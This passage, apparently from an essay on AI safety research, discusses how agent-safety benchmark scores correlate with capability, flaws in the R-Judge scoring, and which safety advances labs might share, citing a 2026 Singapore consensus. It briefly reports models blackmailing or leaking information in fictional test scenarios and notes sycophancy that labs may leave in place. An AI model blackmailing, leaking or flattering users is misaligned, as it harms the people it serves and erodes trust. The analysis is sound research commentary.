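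Newer work on AI agents suggests that the link between safety scores and general knowledge can depend on which score is used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks of agent safety. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides which were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

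R-Judge's official score was also flawed, because a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. A company could make its model look good by choosing a measure that happens to favor it, without training the model to be safer.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a correlation found in a small sample can disappear in a larger one. With seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren's sample of 26 models was larger, but some came from the same family, so it contained fewer than 26 independent cases.

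In some tests, more knowledgeable models behaved worse. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with good behaviour in these scenarios, compared with 0.60 for success at ordinary retail tasks. They ran each model only once per benchmark and describe the analysis as exploratory. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks, cites preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave.

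This may be partly because a more capable model has more ways to do harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might rate as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

These results suggest that labs are most likely to neglect behaviour that gets worse with capability, particularly if customers don't mind it. A lab that improves its model will usually also improve the model's knowledge of facts and moral norms, but it has less commercial reason to work on behaviour of this kind. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a lab might even lose users by making its model less sycophantic.

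### Which safety advances cost little to share?

Some safety work may give a lab so little advantage that it could share the results freely. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The group agreed that certain safety advances give little competitive edge and serve a common interest, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Its examples were some verification mechanisms, risk management standards and risk evaluations, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

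Bucknall and colleagues, whose work the Singapore group cited, were more cautious about evaluations. In each of four areas, they examined whether cooperation between rival countries risked making AI more capable everywhere, helping a rival catch up, revealing sensitive information, or giving a rival a chance to do harm.

- **Verification mechanisms** check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This doesn't show anyone how to build a better model, but inspectors might learn about a data centre's equipment and security.
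- **Protocols** write down good practice that all sides already know, so they reveal little. A country or company may still try to shape them in its own favour.
- **Shared infrastructure**, such as software and computing power for experiments, has many uses, and a partner could use it for capability research or hide a back door in it.
- **Evaluations** can require secret knowledge, for example about biological weapons.

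They judged the first two areas less challenging for cooperation than the last two. Sharing safety technology has some precedent, even between enemies. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accident with a Soviet weapon could have started a war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

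Labs' actual releases only partly match these two lists. Labs publish protocols as safety frameworks, although legal deadlines probably encouraged this. They also give away testing software such as Petri, which belongs to the more difficult area of infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues, however, made an exception for general testing frameworks like the British government's Inspect, which they thought unlikely to reveal anything sensitive. Labs publish many evaluation results but share some biology and hacking tests only within the Frontier Model Forum.

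Labs and countries differ most over research that improves products. Countries worry about losing a military or strategic advantage, while labs also worry about losing customers. A lab might therefore release a tool that would make a government nervous, but keep preference data private even though it has no military value.

A lab earns little from a safety advance that offers little competitive edge, even if sharing it would do the lab little harm. For example, labs could probably share much of the research on proving that an AI system is safe without helping a competitor's current products, yet Delaney and colleagues found only two papers in the whole area of safety by design. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million toward work of this kind. The areas that the Singapore group considered easiest to share may also need outside funding.

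Sharing also doesn't guarantee that labs will use what they get. The Singapore group found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and called for giving developers stronger incentives to adopt them. Even a free safety method takes staff time to apply and may slow a product. A lab that skips this work keeps all the savings, while other people bear part of the risk.
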